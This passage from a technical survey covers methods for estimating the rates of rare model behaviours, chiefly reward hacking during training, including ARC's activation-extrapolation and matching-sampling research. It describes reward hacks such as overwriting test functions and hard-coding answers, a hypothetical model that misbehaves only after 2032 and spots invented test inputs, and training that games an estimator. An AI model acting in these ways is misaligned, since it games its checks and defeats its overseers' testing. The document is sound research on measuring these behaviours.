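Extrapolating across models has the same problem that ruined EleutherAI's early estimates. The slope comes from failures in the altered or mixed models, so if the original model usually hacks in another way, the extrapolation estimates the rate of the wrong exploit.

We can add a second exploit to the earlier invented case. Route B, overwriting the test function, produces the rates already given. The altered model avoids route A, hard-coding the expected answers, so route A becomes more common as α approaches 1.

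| α | Route B | Route A | True total | Line through the first two totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.030 | 0.0006 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0070 | 0.0031 |
| 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0100 | 0.011 | 0.0010 |

The forecast is 11 times too low. The first two measurements don't reveal the error, since 100 rollouts at α = 0.7 have only about a 6% chance of containing a hack by route A. In this mild case, a few hundred rollouts at α = 0.9 would reveal the bend. If all the rates near α = 1 were a thousand times lower, those rollouts would almost certainly contain no hacks.

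Missing a route can only make the forecast too low, apart from the effects of sampling noise and the flattening near 100%. If each route's log rate is a straight line in α, the log of the total rate curves upwards, so it lies above a line extended from two of its points. Pooling prompts with different slopes and fitting one line to the average causes the same error, so it is safer to fit each prompt separately.

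One partial defence is to build several altered models that favour different exploits and use the highest of their forecasts. Missed exploits lower every forecast, so the highest is the least misleading. The true rate could still be higher, because the forecasts would all leave out any exploit that none of the altered models uses.

### Finding a second model that hacks

For harmful requests, removing the refusal direction is an easy way to make an altered model. There is no equally standard method for reward hacking. The second model has to hack often on the same problems and use the same set of tokens, and its logits must be accessible. Running both models also roughly doubles the compute needed for each rollout.

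A developer who has already trained a model to stop hacking can use the checkpoints from before and after that training. Reichherzer and colleagues' method fits this situation and would estimate how much hacking remains. The model that hacks often could instead be a checkpoint from a run in which hacking came to dominate, though this exists only if a run has already gone wrong. It could also be a copy fine-tuned on known exploits, such as EleutherAI's donor. Extrapolating from the donor would probably capture the very low early rate of deliberate hacking but miss accidental hacking.

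A first trial could use the test-overwriting problems from Wong and colleagues and would need little compute. The untrained model already hacked occasionally and the trained copy hacked most of the time, so mixing the two would give a path with a measurable rate at both ends. About 100,000 plain rollouts would estimate the lower rate to within about 10%. The problems have one main loophole, so a good result would show that the line holds for a single exploit in full-length programs. Testing whether it still holds when the exploit changes would require problems with at least two loopholes and a second model that had learned only one of them.

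## Can activations give a probability when no example has been found?

Activation extrapolation can estimate a probability without any examples of the rare behaviour, whereas the methods described so far all need examples, even if only from a proposal or an altered model. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations or logits, and fits a probability distribution to them. The estimate is the share of that distribution in the region where the rare event would happen, even if none of the recorded inputs came close to that region.

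*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024, Alignment Research Center; published at ICLR 2025) compared two activation methods with two forms of importance sampling. Importance sampling gave better estimates. A 2026 re-test on the same benchmark put the activation methods ahead, mainly because it scored estimates of zero differently.

### An event simple enough to check

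The benchmark tests estimates of how often a small language model, given a random input, scores one particular token, such as "tree", above all others, which is a rare event. The model always picks its top-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the input, whereas a hack rate on a fixed prompt comes from randomness in the output. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) notes that this makes little mathematical difference, because the random draws that select each output token can count as part of the input.

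The three models have one, two and four transformer layers, with 512 activations per token at each layer. Wu and Hilton ran them on eight input distributions. Four of these consist of random hexadecimal characters, random English words, Python tokens ending in a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The other four are labeled camel, if, spanish and icl (in-context learning). In every distribution, each token is independent of the others, so most inputs look like gibberish.

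For each distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They estimated the reference rates by plain sampling on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs, while the estimation methods had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Within that smaller budget, plain sampling has a 48% chance of finding at least one example of a token with a rate of 10⁻⁵, and a 1 in 15,000 chance at 10⁻⁹. The reference rates are also imprecise near 10⁻⁹, where the full sample gives about four examples and a relative error of 48%.

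### Searching for inputs with gradients

Two of the four methods apply importance sampling to inputs, and both use gradients to build the proposal distribution. The gradient of the target's logit approximates how much replacing the token at a given input position would change that logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input tokens independent and changes only how likely each one is at each position:

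new probability ∝ original probability × e^(s/T).

Here s is the average gradient for putting that token at that position, and the sampler rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A high temperature T keeps the proposal close to the original distribution, so the sampler finds few hits, while a low T concentrates the proposal on a few inputs and makes the weights very uneven.

In the hexadecimal distribution, for example, each of the 16 characters might have a probability of 1/16 at every position. If s/T is 2 for "f" at one position and 0 for the other characters, the chance of an "f" there rises from 6% to 33%. An input's weight is then multiplied by 0.19 if it has an "f" at that position and by 1.4 otherwise.

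ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. Suppose the target wins only when the last two input tokens are the same. No single token helps on average, so the gradients give the sampler nothing to work with. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) addresses this by scoring the whole input:

proposal probability ∝ original probability × e^(target's logit/T).

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS uses a Markov chain, as Dorman and colleagues later did for completions. At each step, it chooses a random position, uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method attackers use to find jailbreak prompts.

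Both methods return zero if they never find an input that makes the model output the target.

### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two extrapolation methods. For each ordinary input, it subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit. The result is zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. GLD fits a normal curve to these differences and estimates the probability of reaching zero. If the average difference is −12 with a standard deviation of 3, zero is four standard deviations away and the estimate is about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is 2.4, zero is five standard deviations away and the estimate is 1 in 3.5 million. A 20% change in the measured standard deviation thus changes the estimate more than a hundredfold. GLD also assumes that the tail is normal, and Hilton says that a normal curve fitted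 to the bulk of the logits described their tails poorly.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) came out of that failure. It works on the 512 activations in the model's last layer, from which one linear step produces the logits, and it has five steps:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the final activations.
2. Change coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which statisticians call whitening.
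3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the likeliest way for the event to happen.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that would make the model output the target.

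In an invented example, the target wins when a + b is at least 8. (In practice b has 511 dimensions, so a single number represents its effect here.) Four inputs give the (a, b) pairs (0, 1), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (5, 2), and a and b are uncorrelated across them. The table shows the sum for every combination of these a and b values, with the four real inputs in bold.

| | b = 1 | b = 4 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
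|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | **1** | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 2 | **5** | 2 | 3 |
| a = 2 | 3 | 6 | **3** | 4 |
| a = 5 | 6 | 9 | 6 | **7** |

No real input reaches 8, but one of the 16 combinations does, so QLD estimates a rate of 1/16. With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the inputs used to compute the reference rates. The computer can count the successful combinations without checking each one: it sorts the values of a, finds the range of a that would succeed with each b, and looks up how many values fall in that range.

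The extra combinations are less informative than new inputs because they reuse the same parts. Suppose the event needs a large a and a large b, and each occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain about 6.6 of each, which gives about 43 successful combinations. An estimate from 43 independent hits would have a relative error of about 15%, but the error here is about 55% because the combinations come from only six or seven large values of a and six or seven of b.

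### When the two parts are not independent

QLD treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If a is large only on Python code and b only on Spanish text, no real input makes both large, so the true rate in the example is zero rather than 1/16.

Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. In the case just described, independence implies a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. If b is instead large on 1% of the inputs where a is large, rather than the 0.01% that independence implies, the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the estimate. The sample would contain about seven inputs with a large a, and probably none of those would also have a large b, so the error would go unnoticed. The correlation would barely change either, since the joint cases add only 25 × 10⁻⁶ to it if "large" means five standard deviations.

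QLD also needs the two parts to contribute about equally, because splitting the event only helps if both parts are common enough to appear in the sample. If a large a occurs on one input in ten million and nearly any b is enough, a sample of 65,536 probably contains no large a, and pairing its values of a with every b cannot create one. Wu and Hilton tried several directions before choosing the shortest successful vector as the one that best met these two conditions.

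### The original result

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = (true rate/estimate) − ln(true rate/estimate) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. For estimates a hundred times too high or too low, the losses are 3.6 and 94 respectively. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

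The search methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with a·x^c + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution, using the true rates of the other target tokens. The constant b makes the zero estimates positive, and a and c correct consistent over- or underestimation. After this adjustment, the loss mostly measures whether a method distinguishes more likely tokens from less likely ones. A method whose estimates were always a thousand times too high would still score well. Plain sampling returns almost all zeros here, so after adjustment it amounts to guessing the best constant for every token.

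Both search methods beat QLD, QLD beat GLD, and GLD barely beat the constant. Averaged over the distributions, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work, suggests that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. The losses varied a good deal between distributions, which Hilton attributes to some being much harder than others.

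The search methods could probably have done even better. ARC describes them as relatively simple and says it left out more advanced samplers because it was more interested in extrapolation. QLD was also held back by a bug in its public code that rejected some valid solutions near a boundary, and fixing the bug improved its results.

### A re-test without the adjustment

Parulekar and Liu found that bug when they re-ran the benchmark for *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They mainly object that the original scoring adjusts estimates using the true rates, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have. They score the raw estimates, with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The table gives average losses over the eight distributions, in the version that penalises over- and underestimates about equally. GA-AMLS is their own activation-based sampler.

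| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Across the 24 pairings of model and distribution, a search method beat QLD only twice, both times with ITGIS on the icl distribution. MHIS's worst losses were 1,490 on the capital-letters distribution for the one-layer model, and 948 and 1,167 on camel for the two larger models.

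Most of this reversal comes from the zeros. The new formula gives a loss of about 3 for a tenfold error and about 16 for a hundredfold error. For a zero, the loss is about 30 when the true rate is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. Treating a zero as a claim that the event never happens seems harsh, since a sensible tester who found no example would not report the rate as zero. But Wu and Hilton's adjustment is too generous, because it adds information that the search did not produce. Together, the two scorings suggest that searching is informative when it finds examples, but that in this range it often finds none.

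QLD's estimates are still poor, despite its lead. A loss of 47 corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 650 on every token, though a few very bad estimates could account for much of the average. QLD tends to overestimate, and the problem gets worse as events get rarer. On the four-layer model, its average loss corresponds to a factor of about 46 for rates above 5 × 10⁻⁷, and about 2,500 for rates between roughly 1 and 5 in a billion. Calibrating QLD on events common enough to count would therefore not correct its estimates for rare ones.

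### Replacing independence with a fitted tail

Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS replaces QLD's recombination with a search through activations. It starts with 2,000 sets of final-layer activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40%, copies them to get back to 2,000, and randomly perturbs the copies without letting any score fall below the cut-off. It repeats this until the target's logit is the highest. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. Since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages, none of which requires sampling a rare event.

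To decide which activations are plausible for its random moves, the method uses a distribution fitted to 65,536 ordinary inputs. The choice of tail for this fitted distribution had a large effect in a check on 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution. With a normal curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With a heavier-tailed curve, the Student t with five degrees of freedom, only one was that far off, and with an even heavier tail, none were. The choice mattered much less on two other distributions. Ordinary inputs provide little evidence about which tail is right, so Parulekar and Liu tuned it on tokens with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which they could count with little compute, and assumed that the choice would carry over.

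GA-AMLS also used far more compute than the other methods, taking 300 to 400 times as long per estimate as QLD and several times as long as the search methods. Its advantage is greatest for the rarest tokens. For rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger models. QLD also did better when the loss penalised underestimates heavily, because it mostly overestimates.

Both activation methods may also count activations that no possible input would cause. The set of activations that would produce "tree" is easy to describe, but it may include some of these. A search that finds an actual input doesn't have this problem.

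### The winning methods also used internals

ITGIS and MHIS both depend on gradients, and computing a gradient means tracing the target's logit back through every layer of the network, whereas QLD uses only the last layer. The original result therefore does not clearly favor testing a model from outside over looking inside it. When an audience member asked in what sense QLD looked inside the model at all, Hilton replied that the split between "white-box" and "black-box" methods was a little arbitrary, since the supposedly black-box methods used gradients too.

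Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. Activation extrapolation can give a probability without giving an example, and Wu and Hilton (2025) call it "non-constructive" for this reason in their conference slides. The benchmark therefore compares two uses of internals, one to find examples and the other to estimate a rate without any, rather than testing whether internals help.

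This difference also matters for training. Developers commonly use adversarial training to make a bad behaviour rarer, looking for inputs that cause it and training the model to respond differently. Importance sampling fits easily into this because the inputs it finds can serve as training data. The aims differ slightly, as Hilton points out, because an adversary needs only one input that works, while a probability estimate has to cover the whole range of such inputs in roughly their natural proportions.

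Developers can also train a model using an extrapolated estimate. If the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, they can adjust the weights to lower it without finding any bad inputs. A related method, latent adversarial training, searches for changes to the activations that would cause bad outputs and trains the model to resist them. Both methods can be gamed. QLD's estimate depends on how often a and b are each large, so training could lower it by making them large less often but always on the same inputs. If each were large on 1 input in 100,000, and always together, the true rate would be 10⁻⁵ but the estimate would be 10⁻¹⁰.

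### Why want an estimate without an example?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept working on extrapolation after the method lost in ARC's own comparison, because in some cases a search has no realistic chance of finding an example. ARC describes a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. No computer can find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate. If the output is treated as random, it is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

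Hilton's other example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it invented newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. Suppose the model checks three things, each with its own neuron, and misbehaves only if all three neurons fire. A method that examined the network might detect this structure and estimate the chance of all three firing from how often each one fires, even if nobody could write a newspaper that set off all three. If each fired on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, the estimate would be one in a billion. QLD does something similar with two parts, but it splits the activations by a general formula, without analysing what the network computes. An earlier ARC post, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, describes methods that model the network's inner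 workings more closely.

The case for estimating without examples is weaker for reward hacking during training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only after the model has produced it, so about a million rollouts would reveal any exploit that matters to a run of that length. Finding it may take a lot of compute, but it is feasible, unlike inverting a hash. An activation method could reduce that compute or give an answer before the run begins. An audience member asked Hilton why the rate on one input distribution should be evidence about the rate on a different one met later, and Hilton had no complete answer. This objection to Hilton's programme has less force for a training run, because the developer usually knows the prompts in advance.

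### From one token to a whole rollout

The benchmark's event is a single output token from one pass through a tiny model, which is very different from a reward hack. Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a filter could block a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world.

Single tokens are also easier to handle when a model samples its output, as it does in reinforcement learning. The benchmark's models always choose the top-scoring token, so each input either triggers the event or doesn't. A model that samples gives every possible next token an exact probability. If a token has a one-in-ten-million chance of coming next, the tester can compute that from the logits without waiting for the token to appear or fitting a tail. Reward hacking is harder because no single token makes a program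 an exploit. The tester has to add up the probabilities of every continuation that the judge would count as an exploit, and there are far too many to list.

In principle, the event can be arbitrarily complicated. ARC suggests defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that a second model outputs "yes" when asked whether the code has bugs, and a reward hack could be defined the same way. ITGIS and MHIS would then need gradients through the sampled tokens and the judge. QLD would need one set of activations that determines the verdict by a simple step, as the last layer determines the next token. A rollout has no such layer because it consists of thousands of forward passes, with a token chosen at random after each, and an agent may also run code between them. Hilton called the prospect of handling all of this "scarily ambitious" when asked about threats that unfold over many steps,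 and agreed that a useful method would have to do it.

ITGIS requires independent input tokens, which real coding problems don't have, and MHIS is much easier to run with independent tokens. The extrapolation methods, QLD and GLD, need only recorded activations, so they could be run on ordinary prompts without modification. It is unknown whether their assumptions would hold on those prompts or in models with billions of parameters. As of December 2026, all published tests of QLD and GA-AMLS seem to use models of at most four layers.

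For whole rollouts, researchers have instead used activations to guide sampling. An ideal guide would give the probability that each unfinished rollout ends in the event. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is the rate the tester wants to know. Training a second model to predict it is also hard, because ordinary rollouts contain so few examples of the event. The guide therefore has to be approximate, and the estimate should not depend on the guide being correct.

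The sampler that Liu and colleagues built sorts unfinished answers into groups by the model's internal representations and gives each group about the same number of continuations. It adjusts the weights of the continuations so that each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, with 98 in one group and two in another. After the reallocation, each group has 50 continuations, which weigh 0.98/50 each in the large group and 0.02/50 each in the small one. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the sampler forms the groups. If the activations don't predict where an answer is heading, the method is less efficient, but its estimate is still correct on average.

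This relies much less on activations than QLD does, since an error in QLD's assumption directly affects the estimate. The samples also remain usable if the tester later changes the definition of the event, which would help with reward hacking because papers define hacks differently. But like ITGIS and MHIS, the method returns an estimate of zero if none of its answers contains a hack.

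## Should understanding a network's structure beat sampling in principle?

ARC wants to estimate an event's probability from a network's weights, because sampling gives an estimate of zero when no sample contains the event. It argues that such an estimate should always be able to match random sampling, and should do far better on networks with a lot of structure. So far there is good evidence for this on some random networks, but very little on trained ones.

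ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example much like the one about the year 2032. A model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, independently of the others, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials to produce one catastrophe on average. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from a million trials and multiply the results, which takes three million trials in all.

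Three million trials is a bare minimum, because a million per condition gives only one expected hit for each. In about three runs out of four, at least one condition will get no hits, which makes the estimated product zero. With 300 million trials in total, the typical error falls to about 17%. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ trials for the same accuracy, or about 100 billion times as many.

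The reduction in trials depends on the conditions being independent, which the trials cannot confirm. As with QLD, the estimate would be far too low if the conditions tended to occur together. ARC wants to derive facts like independence from the network's structure.

ARC imagines an explanation written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to compute the estimate. People would not have to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. Most interpretability research instead aims for a partial understanding that a person can follow.

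### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let M be a network architecture, θ its weights and M_θ(x) its output on input x. The output could be a judge's verdict, with 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the catastrophe rate. In the first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ. For any tolerance ε > 0, the estimator must meet three requirements:

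1. It runs in at most a constant times the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where E is the average over random inputs and Var the variance.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives an expected squared error of exactly ε² Var[M_θ(x)], so a method meets the first two requirements if it matches sampling's accuracy in about the same time.

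ARC illustrates "mechanistic" with an example but has no formal definition. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0 and contains nothing else of use. The estimator runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. The rule of three is not mechanistic by this standard, since it uses the rollouts already drawn to infer the rate on unseen ones.

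ARC expects the estimator to keep up with sampling despite this handicap, because it thinks any deviation from a simple prediction that is too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation can describe. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Multiplying probabilities gate by gate gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, and the explanation for the difference is that x₂ appears in both pairs.

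Some deviations from 50% have no deeper cause. A circuit with 100 input bits might depend on only ten of them and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies the ten bits, and the estimator checks their combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it does only somewhat better than sampling. This is why ARC conjectures only that its estimators can match sampling in every case.

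### When the explanation contains the answer

The first version has a loophole. The explanation can be any short string, so it can contain the average output, which the estimator can copy without analysing anything.

ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input c, the context, which the explanation cannot depend on. The estimator must now be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts:

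E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For reward hacking, c could be a coding problem and x the random draws that produce a rollout. The average over x is then the hack rate on that problem. If there are far more possible problems than weights, the explanation is too short to list every rate, so it has to help the estimator work out the rate for a new problem.

The revised principle requires only that a good explanation exist. In a further variant, which ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm has to find the explanation during training. The training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The explaining algorithm E receives the same seed, follows the training process and produces an explanation E(s) in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error bound applies on average over both seeds and contexts. If explaining took as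 long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Watching a network train could reveal structure that can't be found by analysing its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training wouldn't reveal the network's structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by one of ARC's researchers, proposes recording each piece of structure as training adds it. Nobody has yet built an algorithm that does this for a realistic network.

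### What matching sampling means for a rare event

Suppose the output is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p), or about p when p is small, so the principle allows a typical error of ε√p. The relative error is then ε/√p, which equals the relative error of 1/√(np) for plain sampling with n = 1/ε² samples. The typical error is smaller than p only when 1/ε² is greater than 1/p.

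The table shows the allowed error for an estimator with enough time for a million runs of the network.

| True rate p | Allowed typical error | Error relative to p |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 10 times |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | a million times |

An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is within the bound whenever p is below about ε². So even a complete proof of the matching sampling principle would not guarantee a useful estimate for any event too rare to appear in a sample that uses the same amount of compute. In the three-condition example, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is far more accurate than the principle requires.

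Averaging over contexts weakens the guarantee further for problems with low rates. Suppose one of 1,000 coding problems has a hack rate of 10% and the other 999 have a rate of one in a million. With time for 10,000 runs per problem, the bound allows a typical error of nearly 10⁻⁴ on every problem, so the estimates for those 999 could all be almost 100 times the true rate.

Any gain on rare events must therefore come from structure that lets an estimator do better than the principle requires. ARC argues that an estimator that matches sampling on every network, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones, should do much better than sampling on trained networks because they contain so much structure. This is plausible, but it is a separate claim, and only results on rare events can test it directly.

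### Random networks

The most complete results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every neuron. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through the network.

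Cumulant propagation summarizes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution, and passes these from layer to layer. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance (or the covariance, for two neurons), and the third measures lopsidedness. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. The method starts from the known cumulants of the input and updates them exactly at each matrix multiplication. At each activation function, it uses a polynomial approximation and drops cumulants above a chosen order K. For example, if a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the activation function replaces negative values with zero, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

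This works because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, which makes its input nearly normal. The higher cumulants shrink as the width n grows, and the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a small enough tolerance ε, their best method needs time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling.

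In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, using the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling, the best versions of the method had a squared error around 1,000 times lower with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling's error does not grow with depth, whereas Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error grows roughly as (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. The comparison counts operations rather than time, and according to a footnote in ARC's summary of the paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the unoptimised code often took longer than sampling.

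The rare-event test matters more here. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron in the fourth hidden layer would receive an input above 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities of about 1.8 in a million, which is 100 times below 1/5,695. Plain sampling would need about six million samples for that accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as many. Their method outperformed every alternative until the probability was almost 10,000 times below 1/5,695, although at the lowest probabilities no method did much better than estimating zero.

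The alternatives included fitting a normal curve to sampled values, much like GLD. Most of that method's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant from samples helped, and calculating it from the weights helped more. Using the weights gave a better estimate of a rare event than the same amount of sampling, even when the samples were extrapolated. This is the strongest evidence so far for ARC's programme, but the event is a single threshold in a random network, where nearly normal activations make the tail unusually predictable.

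### Many conditions at once, and one trained layer

Another group of problems extends the three-condition example to many conditions that are not exactly independent. In one, each of k conditions requires a random input to lie on a particular side of a randomly chosen plane through the origin, and the task is to estimate the probability that all k hold. If the conditions were independent, the probability would be 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 conditions, but the planes are usually slightly correlated.

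ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a method that multiplies in one condition at a time. After each step it simplifies the running product, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final answer given what the remaining conditions might look like. The same approach can estimate how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. On both problems, it matches or beats sampling up to logarithmic factors. It falls further behind sampling on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, a quantity similar to the determinant but much harder to compute. Since these are again guarantees about squared error, they don't ensure good relative accuracy when the answer is tiny.

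None of these problems needs an explanation, because random weights contain no learned structure. They therefore test whether an estimator can handle randomness, but not whether knowledge of learned structure helps. ARC calls them the "base case" of its programme, by analogy with a proof by induction. The "inductive step" would be to update an explanation after each step of training.

ARC has started with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work here, because training can make high-order cumulants the most important ones. ARC instead approximates the network with a polynomial and gives the estimator the coefficients as the explanation. It believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built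 from them. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For smaller but still large layers, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025. According to a 2026 overview from inside ARC, the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and used.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to improve on ARC's methods for random MLPs. Entrants wrote programs that took a network's weights and estimated the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. Each program's score was its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and lower scores were better. The share counted in the score could not fall below a set minimum. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected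 the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

Sampling did better in Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. These differed a lot from plain sampling, as many entrants replaced random inputs with evenly spread sets and skipped neurons that rarely fired. jamesrahenry's survey of the published entries, *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), reports that a new mechanistic method cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%. Its squared error was still about eight times that of sampling with the best evenly spread inputs on the same networks.

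The team behind that method, Puffi, also combined the two approaches. It calculated the ninth-layer activations from the weights, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. According to jamesrahenry, this reduced the final squared error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. Knowledge of the network's internals modestly improved an already good sampler.

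For Phase 2, the organisers changed the network size to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with the stated aim of making cumulant methods more competitive. This cut the ratio of depth to width by a factor of eight. If the conjectured (L/n)^K scaling holds, that alone would reduce the squared error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500. The computing budget grew in line with the networks, so it still allowed plain sampling to use about 65,000 inputs.

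The ranking reversed. In *Everything we tried* (September 2026), 504aldo, a solo entrant in around tenth place, reported a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ from a version of third-order cumulant propagation. This was more than 200 times lower than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for pure sampling. The entry included some constants fitted on eight public networks. 504aldo also tried adding sampled corrections, but the best one reduced the variance by a factor of 1.5, and improving the score required a factor of at least 33.

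Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. As of early December, the organisers did not seem to have published final results, and the September leaders had not described their methods. So far, sampling has done better on narrow, deep networks, and analysis of the weights has done better on wide, shallow ones. The contest scored average activations, so it provides no evidence about rare events.

### From random networks to language models

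The principle is hard to refute as long as "mechanistic" is undefined, because ARC could reject any counterexample for using the wrong kind of estimator. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough about particular cases to know what they are trying to build. The specific problems have clear tests of success, and Phase 1 of the contest shows that a method can fail one. But failures of known methods cannot show that no better method exists.

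The general conjecture is also very bold. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies. The matching sampling principle could be false in general but still hold for the networks that matter, or it could be true but depend on explanations that take too long to find.

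Real inputs seem to pose a further difficulty, because nobody can write the distribution of users' requests as a formula. According to the overview from inside ARC, it is acceptable to learn about the inputs from samples, because nature has not been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas a trained model may have been. Reward hacking during training may be an easier case because the whole calculation is, in principle, specified. The developer has the list of prompts, the random draws that select tokens follow a known distribution, and the grader is a program or another network.

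In practice, using a network's structure to beat sampling is far beyond current methods. Even an exact estimate would only give the rate at which the judge flags rollouts, including its mistakes. ARC's proposed remedy is to detect when a model gets a good score for an unusual reason, which would address reward hacking directly. The same overview describes this as mostly on hold, and its author cannot say how it would work.

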